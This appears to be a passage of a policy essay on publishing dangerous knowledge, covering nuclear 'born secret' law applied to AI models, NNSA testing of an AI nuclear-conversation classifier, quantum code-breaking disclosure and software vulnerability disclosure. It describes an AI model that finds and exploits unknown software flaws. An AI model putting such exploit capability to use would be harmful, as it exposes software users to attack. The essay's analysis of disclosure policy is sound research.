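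The United States and Australia signed an agreement covering Silex's laser enrichment technology in 1999. In 2001 the US Energy Department declared certain privately produced information about the process to be Restricted Data, a very unusual step. Silex had good reasons to comply because it had an American partner and hoped to sell to American customers. Morland had less reason to comply, since he only needed someone to print his work. The classification covered technical details, while the general idea remained public. Anyone could learn that laser enrichment looked promising, partly because a company has to tell its investors what it is selling.

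### Can a chatbot's answer be Restricted Data?

A language model learns from far more unclassified physics than Morland could have read, and a user can ask it to combine what it has learned. Zhang and Henderson think that an answer explaining how to build a nuclear weapon may well communicate Restricted Data, even if all the information came from public sources. That conclusion follows from the government's position in 1979, but no court has applied the doctrine to an AI model.

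Zhang and Henderson expect the law to treat a model differently depending on how its developer releases it. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter the answers, so perhaps only a dangerous answer would be secret. But if a company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, it cannot take them back or filter the answers other people get from them. They suggest that the weights might be Restricted Data as soon as they encode a nuclear secret. A developer could then possess and publish the secret without knowing that it existed.

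It is unclear whether such a developer would be guilty of anything. A prosecutor would at least have to show that the company had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States. According to Zhang and Henderson, Warren more or less assumed this once the government had shown that Morland's information could do harm. They add that a company's own public warnings about the nuclear risks of AI might count against it. If courts agreed, companies would have a reason to stop publishing such warnings, which would hurt defenders. But Energy Department officials had told *The Progressive* that a particular article contained secrets, whereas a company that warns about future models in general may not know of any particular secret its model can reveal.

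A chatbot's bomb design may also be wrong, and an official who points out the mistake has revealed something about the right one.

### How the government checks a model for secrets

AI developers cannot check a model's answers against a list of nuclear secrets because they are not allowed to see the list. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for American nuclear weapons, has therefore tested some models itself. It began testing a model from the AI company Anthropic in April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that nobody had used such an advanced model in a top secret environment before. The two organisations did not disclose their findings.

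After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency had written the list at a classification level that let the company see it. Anthropic used it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. Because the company could not show its users' conversations to the NNSA, it tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%.

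Those figures imply that about three-quarters of the prompts were harmful, so if there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless conversations could still pass that test without a mistake. Nearly all conversations with real users are harmless, so even a small error rate could produce far more false alarms than genuine warnings. Anthropic did find that the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless.

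Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the industry, called the project "security theater". In the institute's *Anthropic has a plan*, she argues that the classifier is pointless if the model never had access to nuclear secrets. But Morland had no access either, and the government still thought he had found a secret. Her objection is stronger if she means that current models may not be able to do what Morland did, but outsiders cannot judge that while the test results remain secret.

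Her objection would also be weaker if developers trained models directly on secrets. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let AI companies do this with classified military data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The examples were surveillance reports and battlefield assessments, not bomb designs. Separately, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud system for Restricted Data, built with Amazon. A model trained on such material would itself need to be guarded as a secret.

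The arrangement with Anthropic also depended on the company and the government staying on good terms. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with the company (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's own ban (Federal Times, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). It is unclear whether the nuclear testing has continued. Only the NNSA can give a developer a judgement that depends on nuclear secrets, and Zhang and Henderson worry that smaller companies have no clear way to ask for one.

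### Why bombs are a special case

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson, though he had wanted to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards. In the US government's Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s, young physicists without access to secrets had already produced a credible design. Most countries without a bomb lack the plutonium or enriched uranium. Secrecy about the basic design cannot be what stops them if students and newly qualified physicists can work it out. Making the material usually takes large, expensive plants, which inspectors and satellites have some chance of finding.

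The born-secret doctrine suits nuclear weapons partly because secrecy can fail without causing disaster. A newspaper published Hansen's letter, but nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from the letter alone. Secrecy probably slows a country down and makes its mistakes more damaging to its program, as withholding the carbon figure did for Germany. That delay is valuable when diplomats or inspectors can use the time. Secrecy is probably most useful for details of enrichment, which bear directly on how a country gets fissile material.

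The subject also has fairly clear boundaries. Few people outside government need to know how to design a warhead, so hiding the details does little harm, although Morland had a point about public debate. In biology, by contrast, the same knowledge of how a microbe infects people may be necessary for a vaccine and useful for a weapon, and thousands of ordinary laboratories already have the equipment. A born-secret law for dangerous biology would either cover a great deal of medicine or leave most of the danger outside it. Secrecy might matter more in biology, because materials are a weaker barrier, but a single leak would also do more harm.

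Government had a head start with the bomb too. After 1940 it did most of the important work in its own laboratories, where it could control what people published. With AI, private companies are ahead. Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, acknowledged in FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* that the US government "can no longer set the pace". A government that tried to classify AI work from birth would often learn about an idea after a company had already announced it.

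A general born-secret law would be especially awkward for people compiling a catalogue of dangerous technologies. They might break the law by writing an entry and sending it to a colleague to check. The government would also have to publish its own list to tell everyone else which subjects to avoid.

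## What did openly forecasting quantum code-breaking achieve?

In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a method that would let a quantum computer break the codes that were starting to protect the internet. Nobody had built such a computer, and nobody has yet built one large enough to use the method against a real key. Shor's paper in effect catalogued a single dangerous technology before it existed. Szilard had wanted physicists to keep their fission results secret, but researchers have discussed Shor's method in public for 32 years.

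### What Shor's algorithm would break

Public-key encryption lets two strangers agree on a secret over a line that anyone can tap. Each user publishes one key and keeps a related key private. In RSA, one of the oldest systems, the public key contains a number made by multiplying two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. Multiplying the primes is easy, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover them from a 2,048-bit product (about 617 digits) in a useful time.

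Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding the period of a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the period is four. Raising 7 to half that period gives 49. The number below it, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the number above it, 50, shares the factor 5, which gives both primes. For a real key, the period is too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer can work on a vast number of powers in one combined state, and Shor showed how to make those possibilities interfere so that measuring the result reveals the period. Some starting numbers fail, but a few attempts are usually enough.

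A version of Shor's algorithm also breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which has shorter keys and protects many web connections and most cryptocurrencies. In this system, the user adds a known point on a curve to itself a secret number of times and publishes the resulting point. The algorithm recovers the secret number.

Encryption that relies on a secret key both sides already share would mostly survive quantum computers. But browsers use public-key encryption to agree on that key, so an eavesdropper can record a conversation now, wait for a quantum computer, then use it to recover the key and read the conversation. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Digital signatures, which show who issued a message or a software update, are less urgent because, as Live Trading News' *Post-Quantum Has a Deadline* points out, a forger needs the quantum computer at the time of the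 forgery.

### From a workshop to a deadline

Defenders were slow to respond. Researchers met in Leuven, Belgium, in 2006 for the first international workshop on post-quantum cryptography, meaning codes that should resist quantum computers. In 2015 the National Security Agency, America's code-breaking agency, announced plans to move to such codes, and some cryptographers wondered whether it knew something they didn't.

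In December 2016, the US standards body NIST asked the world's cryptographers for replacement algorithms that could resist quantum code-breaking. It received 82 proposals, accepted 69 as complete, then published those 69 and invited anyone to attack them. NIST narrowed them to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020, and chose four in July 2022. It issued the first three finished standards in August 2024, one for agreeing on keys and two for signatures.

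On 27 October 2026 NIST finalised its timetable for retiring quantum-vulnerable algorithms. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) reports that NIST will discourage their use after 2030 and disallow them under its standards after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to quantum-resistant key agreement by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031. The European Union wants high-risk uses switched by the end of 2030, and Britain wants its highest-priority systems switched by 2031.

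Adoption of post-quantum cryptography has been uneven. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, reported in October 2025 that most of the human traffic reaching it already used post-quantum key agreement. Browser makers had switched it on by default. Post-quantum signatures are much further behind. An October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government, found that agencies had not adequately prepared and that some had not identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*. Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare have set themselves a 2029 deadline. One consultant quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* thinks several large organisations are doing more "quantum signalling" than real work.

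### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, proposed a simple way to work out when to start migrating to quantum-resistant encryption. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the years that migration will take, and *z* the years until someone has a quantum computer that can break today's public-key encryption. If *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, some data will be readable while it still needs to be secret.

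Suppose a hospital starts migrating in 2026. Its records must stay secret for twenty years (*x*), migration takes ten (*y*), and a capable machine arrives in fifteen (*z*), so *x* + *y* exceeds *z* by fifteen years. The last record sent under the old encryption, in 2036, should stay secret until 2056, but the machine could decrypt it in 2041. Even migrating overnight wouldn't protect records an eavesdropper has copied since 2021, because *x* alone is greater than *z*. A shop whose customer data must stay secret for only three years could also take ten years to migrate, because the last data it sent under the old encryption would stop being sensitive two years before the machine arrived.

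These numbers are plausible. National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* mentions secrets that must be kept for ten, twenty or more years, and Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports mainstream estimates that a capable machine is five to twenty years away. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, past transitions took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. The same span counted from 2024 ends between 2034 and 2044, so the 2035 target can be met only if this transition is one of the fastest.

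The inequality also gives a rough measure of how much Shor's openness helped. If nobody had known about the threat until a machine existed, *z* would have been zero when work on replacement encryption began. Every long-lived secret that anyone had recorded would have been readable, and so would new traffic for another decade or more. Publication gave defenders over thirty years of warning, although governments didn't ask for replacements until 22 years after it.

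### SIKE

Openness also improved the replacements. SIKE was a method of agreeing on keys, based on a problem about maps between elliptic curves that cryptographers had been studying since 2011. Its designers included researchers at Microsoft and Amazon, and its small keys made it attractive. NIST kept it through three rounds and chose it for a fourth in early July 2022.

On 30 July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven posted an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's lowest security level in about an hour on one core of an ordinary classical processor. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, in a branch of pure mathematics that few cryptographers followed. Earlier that year, Ward Beullens had broken Rainbow, one of the finalists for signatures, in a weekend on a laptop.

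To break SIKE, a closed committee would have had to include somebody who knew Kani's theorem and thought of applying it, and its organisers could not have known to invite that person. Secret review does sometimes work. In 2014, cryptographers at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, revealed that they had privately designed a quantum-resistant scheme called Soliloquy, found a quantum attack on it and dropped it. But they were checking one design of their own, whereas NIST had 69 designs to check and academics who could make their names by breaking one.

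Google and Cloudflare had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019. They combined it with conventional encryption, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed anyone's traffic. NIST still allows this hybrid approach, which it compares to two padlocks on one door. It is a sensible precaution when conventional encryption may fail against a future quantum computer and the newer scheme is only a few years old.

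The attack on SIKE is strong evidence for publishing proposed defences. It doesn't settle whether researchers should also publish more efficient ways of running Shor's algorithm, because SIKE's attackers could have done their work without them.

### How large a machine?

Today's qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits, often hundreds, into one reliable "logical" qubit. The number of physical qubits needed to break an encryption key is a common measure of how far away the threat is. In 2010, the estimate for a 2,048-bit RSA key was about a billion, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026).

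Later researchers have mostly tried to beat the estimate in Gidney and Ekerå's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). Craig Gidney, who works at Google, lowered it in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), keeping the same assumptions about hardware. Several 2026 estimates are lower still, including those in *The Pinnacle Architecture*, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*.

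| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Superconducting, links between neighbours only |
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, 2025 | under 1 million | about 5 days | The same |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | under 100,000 | about a month | Superconducting, with long-range links |
| *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, March 2026 | about 102,000 | 97 days | Movable atoms |
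| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, October 2026 | about 23,000 | about 3 days | Qubits assumed free of one of the two main kinds of error |

The first two rows are the safest to compare. They show a twentyfold fall in six years, all of it from better algorithms and error correction. The last three rows assume hardware that is harder to build or less proven. As of May 2026, nobody had demonstrated even the basic operations of some of the error-correcting codes behind the lowest figures, according to *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor*. Experimenters have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array, but have run error-corrected computations on at most about 500.

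Published research therefore affects both sides of Mosca's inequality. A better algorithm brings a code-breaking quantum computer closer, but publishing it also warns defenders that they have less time than they thought. Until recently, nearly everyone in the field assumed that the warning mattered more.

### The circuit that Google withheld

In 2025 Gidney found a much more efficient way to attack elliptic curves and, for the first time, met resistance to publishing. He and his colleagues compromised by announcing what the attack would require but withholding the circuit, the sequence of operations that makes it possible, much as some biologists withhold a genetic sequence. In its place they published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why. Their paper, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman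 and colleagues, March 2026), reported that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could break a 256-bit key, compared with about nine million in an earlier estimate. A machine that had done half the work in advance would need about nine minutes, slightly less than the average time Bitcoin takes to record a transaction.

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) explains zero-knowledge proofs with a program that adds two secret numbers and publishes the total, 5. The proof shows that the program ran and produced 5, but nobody can tell from it whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

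Google's secret input was the circuit, and its public program tested that circuit. The circuit adds two points on an elliptic curve, a step that the full attack repeats 28 times. The program generated 9,024 random test inputs from the circuit, so that Google could not choose favourable ones. It then simulated the circuit on every input, which an ordinary computer can do for this step, and counted the qubits and operations. It would have stopped if the circuit had given a wrong answer or exceeded a limit. Other software then turned the record of the run into a short proof that anyone can check.

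A circuit that failed on more than 1% of inputs would have had at most a 0.99^9024 chance of passing, or roughly one in 2^130. Shor's algorithm tolerates a 1% error rate. The circuit that minimised operations used at most 2.1 million of the most resource-intensive kind per addition, plus about 0.2 million for looking up values. Multiplying 2.3 million by 28 gives about 64 million, which is within the 70 million that Google claimed for the whole attack. The proof does not cover Google's estimate of 500,000 physical qubits, which also depends on assumptions about hardware.

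Google proved that it had an improved attack without revealing the circuit, but the first version of the proof was unsound. Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits found bugs in the testing program and used them to forge a valid-looking proof of a circuit with none of the resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stand.

The secret lasted two months. On 1 June, Schrottenloher (2026) published an open design in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*. It used about 1.5% more qubits than the secret one and 6.5% to 10% fewer resource-intensive operations. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) congratulated him and explained that the main ideas were already in the Google team's earlier papers. One of those papers, on a different algorithm, had described a more compact way to multiply, and multiplication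 is the most resource-intensive part of the attack.

Gidney thinks such secrecy will usually fail because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. The first effect is an attention hazard and the second is an idea hazard, and the field is small enough to observe both. He concluded, "We should just publish openly."

Later events support him. More than a hundred people, working with AI agents, competed in a public contest to improve the same step. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the contest's best circuit had less than half of Google's reported figure for the product of qubits and demanding operations. The comparison is loose because the contest set a slightly easier task, but a version adapted to the full attack still used fewer qubits and fewer operations than Google's.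 Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation is an author of both *ECDSA.Fail*, which published the better circuits, and the Google paper, which withheld its circuit.

Google's case for withholding the circuit was reasonable. Elliptic-curve cryptography will take years to replace, and Babbush and colleagues argued that defenders needed to know only how large the threat was and why they should believe it. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, asked other teams to do the same. But Schrottenloher preferred results that others could reproduce, and a single team can defeat the withholding by publishing, as Joliot's laboratory did in 1939. The two months of withholding probably protected nobody, because no machine could run the circuit.

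### The price, and the sceptics

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving to quantum-resistant codes would cost civilian federal agencies about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. That is an eighth of what the American government had authorised for biological defence by early 2009, but the estimate excludes military and intelligence systems and all private companies. The new codes also take up more space. A signature takes 2,420 bytes in the smallest version of NIST's main replacement, compared with 64 in a common elliptic-curve scheme, which is a serious problem for a blockchain that stores every signature.

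Sceptics think much of this money will be wasted. Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked the field in a 2025 paper that reproduced its factoring records with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog. They argued that experimenters had chosen or prepared numbers that were easy to factor, so the records showed almost no progress towards breaking a real key. Companies that sell migration services also profit from alarm. Criminals already steal plenty of data through weak passwords and unpatched software, which the same engineers could be fixing.

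The sceptics are right about the demonstrations, but a poor record so far doesn't show that *z*, the time until a capable machine exists, is large. Gidney, who knows the obstacles better than most, thinks a capable machine within years is unlikely but puts the chance above 10%. That is enough to justify starting the move to the new codes for an organisation whose secrets must last twenty years. The shop only needs to keep its secrets for three years, so it has little reason to do more than buy products that already support the new codes.

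### Why publishing worked here

Shor's paper did help attackers. It gave intelligence agencies a reason to pay for quantum computers, and documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed the NSA working on one as part of a $79.7 million research programme. But the attack requires a machine that only governments and large companies can hope to build, so terrorists and ordinary criminals have gained nothing they can use. Many of the companies building such machines announce their progress, which helps defenders judge how close the attack is to becoming practical. A government could still hide its machine, and recording encrypted traffic to decrypt later is already cheap and almost undetectable.

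The defence is also unusually easy to distribute. Once a browser maker has written the new code, it can reach hundreds of millions of people through an ordinary update, whereas a new vaccine needs factories, trials and nurses. Developing the defence required time more than secrecy. If Shor's method had worked on a laptop in 1994, publishing it would have exposed everyone at once, and privately warning a few software companies might have been wiser.

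Even for quantum code-breaking, the conditions do not hold everywhere. According to Babbush and colleagues, more than 1.7 million bitcoin are held in an early format that exposes the public key. Only the owners can move them to safety, and many have probably lost their private keys or died.

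## What do measurements of software flaw disclosure show?

Quantum code-breaking is a single case, so it cannot show how often publishing a danger helps attackers. Software security has tens of thousands of smaller cases. Programmers keep a public list of flaws, criminals exploit some of them, and researchers can count the attacks.

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each software flaw its own number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. More than 48,000 records appeared in 2025, according to VulnCheck (2026), a company that sells data on software flaws. These records describe weaknesses in programs people already use, whereas a catalogue of unbuilt weapons describes things that may never exist.

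By convention, people who find a software flaw warn those who can repair it before making it public. This practice, called coordinated disclosure, includes a deadline so that the repair can't be delayed indefinitely. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) sets out typical terms. The people responsible for the program get 90 days, or seven if the flaw is critical and attackers are already using it. After they issue a patch (corrected code), Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it. Supporters of the main alternative, full disclosure, would publish everything immediately to make companies fix flaws faster.

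### Counting attacks on bait computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured how disclosing software flaws affects the frequency of attacks. They used records from 14 honeypots, which are internet-connected computers with no legitimate use, so attacks on them are easy to recognise. The records cover 58 days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a CVE database, counted the attempts to exploit each one, and found attempts on only 44 of them.

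In their model, an attack on a random computer succeeds with probability *n*(1 − θ), where *n* is the share of computers that have the flaw and θ is the share of those whose owners have patched it. If 40% of computers run the flawed program, the attacker's chance is 40% before the patch and 4% once nine in ten owners have installed it. Publication helps attackers by telling more of them about the flaw. A patch raises θ, but it also lets attackers find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

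On average, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with flaws that were still secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, though that result could be due to chance.

The first two averages seem to depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between the third and fourth observation periods, but the researchers' table records this as a rise of 1.96. Reversing the sign cuts the estimated effect of publication to about a quarter of an attack a day and almost eliminates the benefit of patching. The paper's regressions also give conflicting results on patching. Patched flaws attract more attacks than public flaws without a patch in one regression, but far fewer in another that adjusts for the ages of the flaw and the patch.

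The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published if there was no patch, and 16 days after if a patch was released at the same time. This suggests that attackers learn from patches. But the data covers only 58 days of traffic spread over more than a year, so first attacks can be dated only roughly, and companies may be quickest to patch the flaws that attackers most want.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a later study, compares fully disclosed flaws with flaws first disclosed only to a limited group. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner and helped attacks spread faster and further. According to a summary from a Temple University course, the total number of attacks was about the same, but more came early. Early attacks are the hardest to defend against because fewer people have installed the patch.

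### Attacks before disclosure

Honeypots mostly catch people who attack at random, but an attacker who has found a secret flaw is more likely to choose his victims. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks on real computers. They searched records of files downloaded on 11 million machines to see whether any malicious files that exploit known flaws had appeared before those flaws became public.

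One study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had known were used this way. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. The shortest lasted 19 days and the longest 30 months, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Day Attacks Long-Lived, Presage Mass Exploitation*. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

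Both sides of the disclosure debate can cite these results. Secrecy kept most criminals from learning of the flaws, but it left victims undefended for most of a year against the few who already knew. The largest increases probably started from a handful of attacks, and some of the growth might have happened without disclosure, since a spreading attack is more likely to be noticed. The method also misses flaws that are still secret, so the count of 18 is a minimum.

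### Most listed flaws go unused

VulnCheck found that attackers used barely 1% of the flaws disclosed in 2025. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that 884 flaws of any age were first seen under attack that year. *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports 495 in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVE records published in those months, down from 1.9% a year earlier.

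The number of newly attacked flaws was running ahead of the 2025 pace, but the list was growing faster, so the fall does not mean that attackers were doing less. Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted only new and serious flaws and found that the number under attack rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

The timing of attacks shows how much the list could have helped attackers. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), attackers in the first half of 2026 had already used 23% of the 495 flaws by the day the CVE record appeared, compared with 29% in the whole of 2025. They cannot have learned of those flaws from the list. Another 15% came under attack within a month of the record appearing, when the announcement may well have mattered. About 30% had been public for more than a year when they were attacked, so many of the victims had probably failed to install an old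 patch.

A criminal who wants to steal data needs only a few useful flaws. If entries in a catalogue of catastrophic technologies led to attacks at a similar rate to software flaws, a list of a hundred would lead to about one attack. There is no good reason to expect the same rate, because a software flaw is far cheaper to exploit than a new weapon is to build. But a low rate of misuse is reassuring only when each misuse does limited harm.

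### More flaws than anyone could repair

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The company decided not to release it to the public. Under an effort called Project Glasswing, it gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could start repairing important software before other developers had similar models.

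In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) said that more than 99% of the many dangerous flaws Anthropic had found had no patch yet, so they described only a few. For some of the others they published a hash, a short string computed from a document that does not let anyone recover the document. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic can publish the document, and anyone can check that it produces the same string. A hash proves only that the company already had the document when it published the hash, whereas Google's zero-knowledge proof also showed that the hidden circuit worked.

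At first, the organisations with access had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May, Anthropic let them share the findings with regulators, software maintainers and the public (Quartz, 2026).

Repairing the flaws was much slower than finding them. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse. Of these, 75 had been patched. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked for fewer reports, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations that owned their code could fix flaws faster. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox.

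The security firm Tuskira estimated that there were 16.5 reports of software flaws for every visible repair, and that a fix would reach a company's computers three to five months after the flaw was privately reported. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) describes the 1,596 reports behind the first estimate as verified. Going by Anthropic's own figures, 1,129 of them appear to have been sent without human checks, because maintainers had asked to receive them unchecked. Some reports in the backlog may therefore not describe real flaws.

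By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws and 5,087 reports to maintainers. It knew that 629 of those reports, about one in eight, had led to patches. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure, 217 fixes, and calls the result "a staggering failure". KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that this figure covers only entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's records, and that outsiders cannot see what companies such as Microsoft repair in their own products.

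VulnCheck found 442 CVE records credited to Anthropic and evidence that attackers had used two of those flaws. It takes the small number of used flaws as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That number is weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had released the model or its findings in April, because most listed flaws go unused and private reporting is supposed to prevent attacks.

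The backlog also made it harder to keep reports secret. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided in October to accept reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because they were receiving so many. The backlog also made a 90-day deadline for publishing flaws hard to enforce. At least 967 of the 1,596 early reports still had no known patch in November, long after 90 days had passed. Publishing them on schedule would have exposed users, but repeatedly extending the deadline would make it meaningless.

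Waiting is also risky. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Users also now have less time to install a patch once it is published. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each. In the honeypot records of 2002 and 2003, the first attack came an average of 16 days after a patch.

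### When there is no patch

Software is a favourable case for openness, even with these delays. When OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019 for fear of misuse, people on both sides of the dispute borrowed arguments from software security. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned that those arguments might not suit other fields. In their framework, whether publication helps attackers more than defenders depends on what attackers already know, who can use the knowledge, and whether defenders have a fix they can spread.

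Publishing a software flaw often reveals little, because flaws are plentiful and fairly easy to find. Anthropic had marked two of its findings as duplicates by September and more than 1,600 by November. This suggests that other people were finding the same flaws, though part of the increase may come from a change in record-keeping. Shevlane and Dafoe reject one common version of this argument, that another researcher will soon publish the same result anyway. Every researcher in a field could say that, so they suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

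Publication most helps people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". The attackers Bilge and Dumitras found using secret flaws were above that zone, and the much larger number who began using the flaws after disclosure were presumably in it. Al-Qaeda's anthrax researchers were probably not skilled enough to be in it.

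Software defenders can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to millions of users, as they did with post-quantum encryption in browsers. Other weaknesses are harder to remove. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He knew of no simple and completely effective remedy except replacing the whole system, so many building owners learned of a danger they could not cheaply fix.

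Disclosing a biological weakness can do more harm than disclosing a software flaw. If nobody were immune to a virus and no vaccine existed, *n* in the honeypot researchers' model would be close to 1 and θ would be zero, so an attack on any given person would be very likely to succeed. If instructions for making the virus were published, more attackers would learn how to make it, and no patch would reduce their chances. HIV still had no vaccine when Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, decades after scientists had identified it. Even a successful vaccine would spread far more slowly than a software update. The model also leaves out contagion, so one successful attack could infect people the attacker had never chosen.

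A public warning can still help when there is no vaccine. Health officials can watch for outbreaks and isolate patients, and funders can refuse to pay for the dangerous work. Most of this requires knowing that the danger exists and roughly how it would appear, but not how to make the virus. The custom of publishing full technical details 45 days after a patch is therefore poorly suited to biology, where there may be no equivalent of a patch.

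## When is a danger so obvious that silence protects no one?

People who publicize a danger often argue that attackers would have thought of it anyway. If that's true, silence mainly hinders the people who could prepare. Most of the disagreement about this argument, the argument from counterfactual availability, is over how anyone could know whether its premise is true.

In 1851 the American locksmith A. C. Hobbs picked locks made by Bramah and Chubb, two of the most trusted English firms, and some people complained that discussing the locks' faults would teach burglars. Hobbs and Dodd, in *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), replied that rogues "know already much more than we can teach them". They argued that honest people needed to know which locks were bad, because dishonest people would be the first to use the knowledge. The book compares this to a scare about London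 milk, in which explaining how milkmen adulterated it taught customers to be careful without teaching the milkmen anything new.

The best argument for the other side comes from the same locks. According to Price, in *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys*, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained the picking method nearly twenty years earlier, but luckily very few people knew about it. Then Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", provided they had the tools and the dexterity. That condition mattered, because Hobbs himself took sixteen days to pick the Bramah lock. But the burglars who could have used the method apparently had not learned it from the encyclopaedia.

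### What defenders miss

Modern versions of the argument rely more on what defenders don't know. Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, modelled a government searching for weaknesses to fix while a terrorist group searches for weaknesses to exploit. Releasing general information speeds up both searches. They found that release is often better when society can make more use of the information than the terrorists can.

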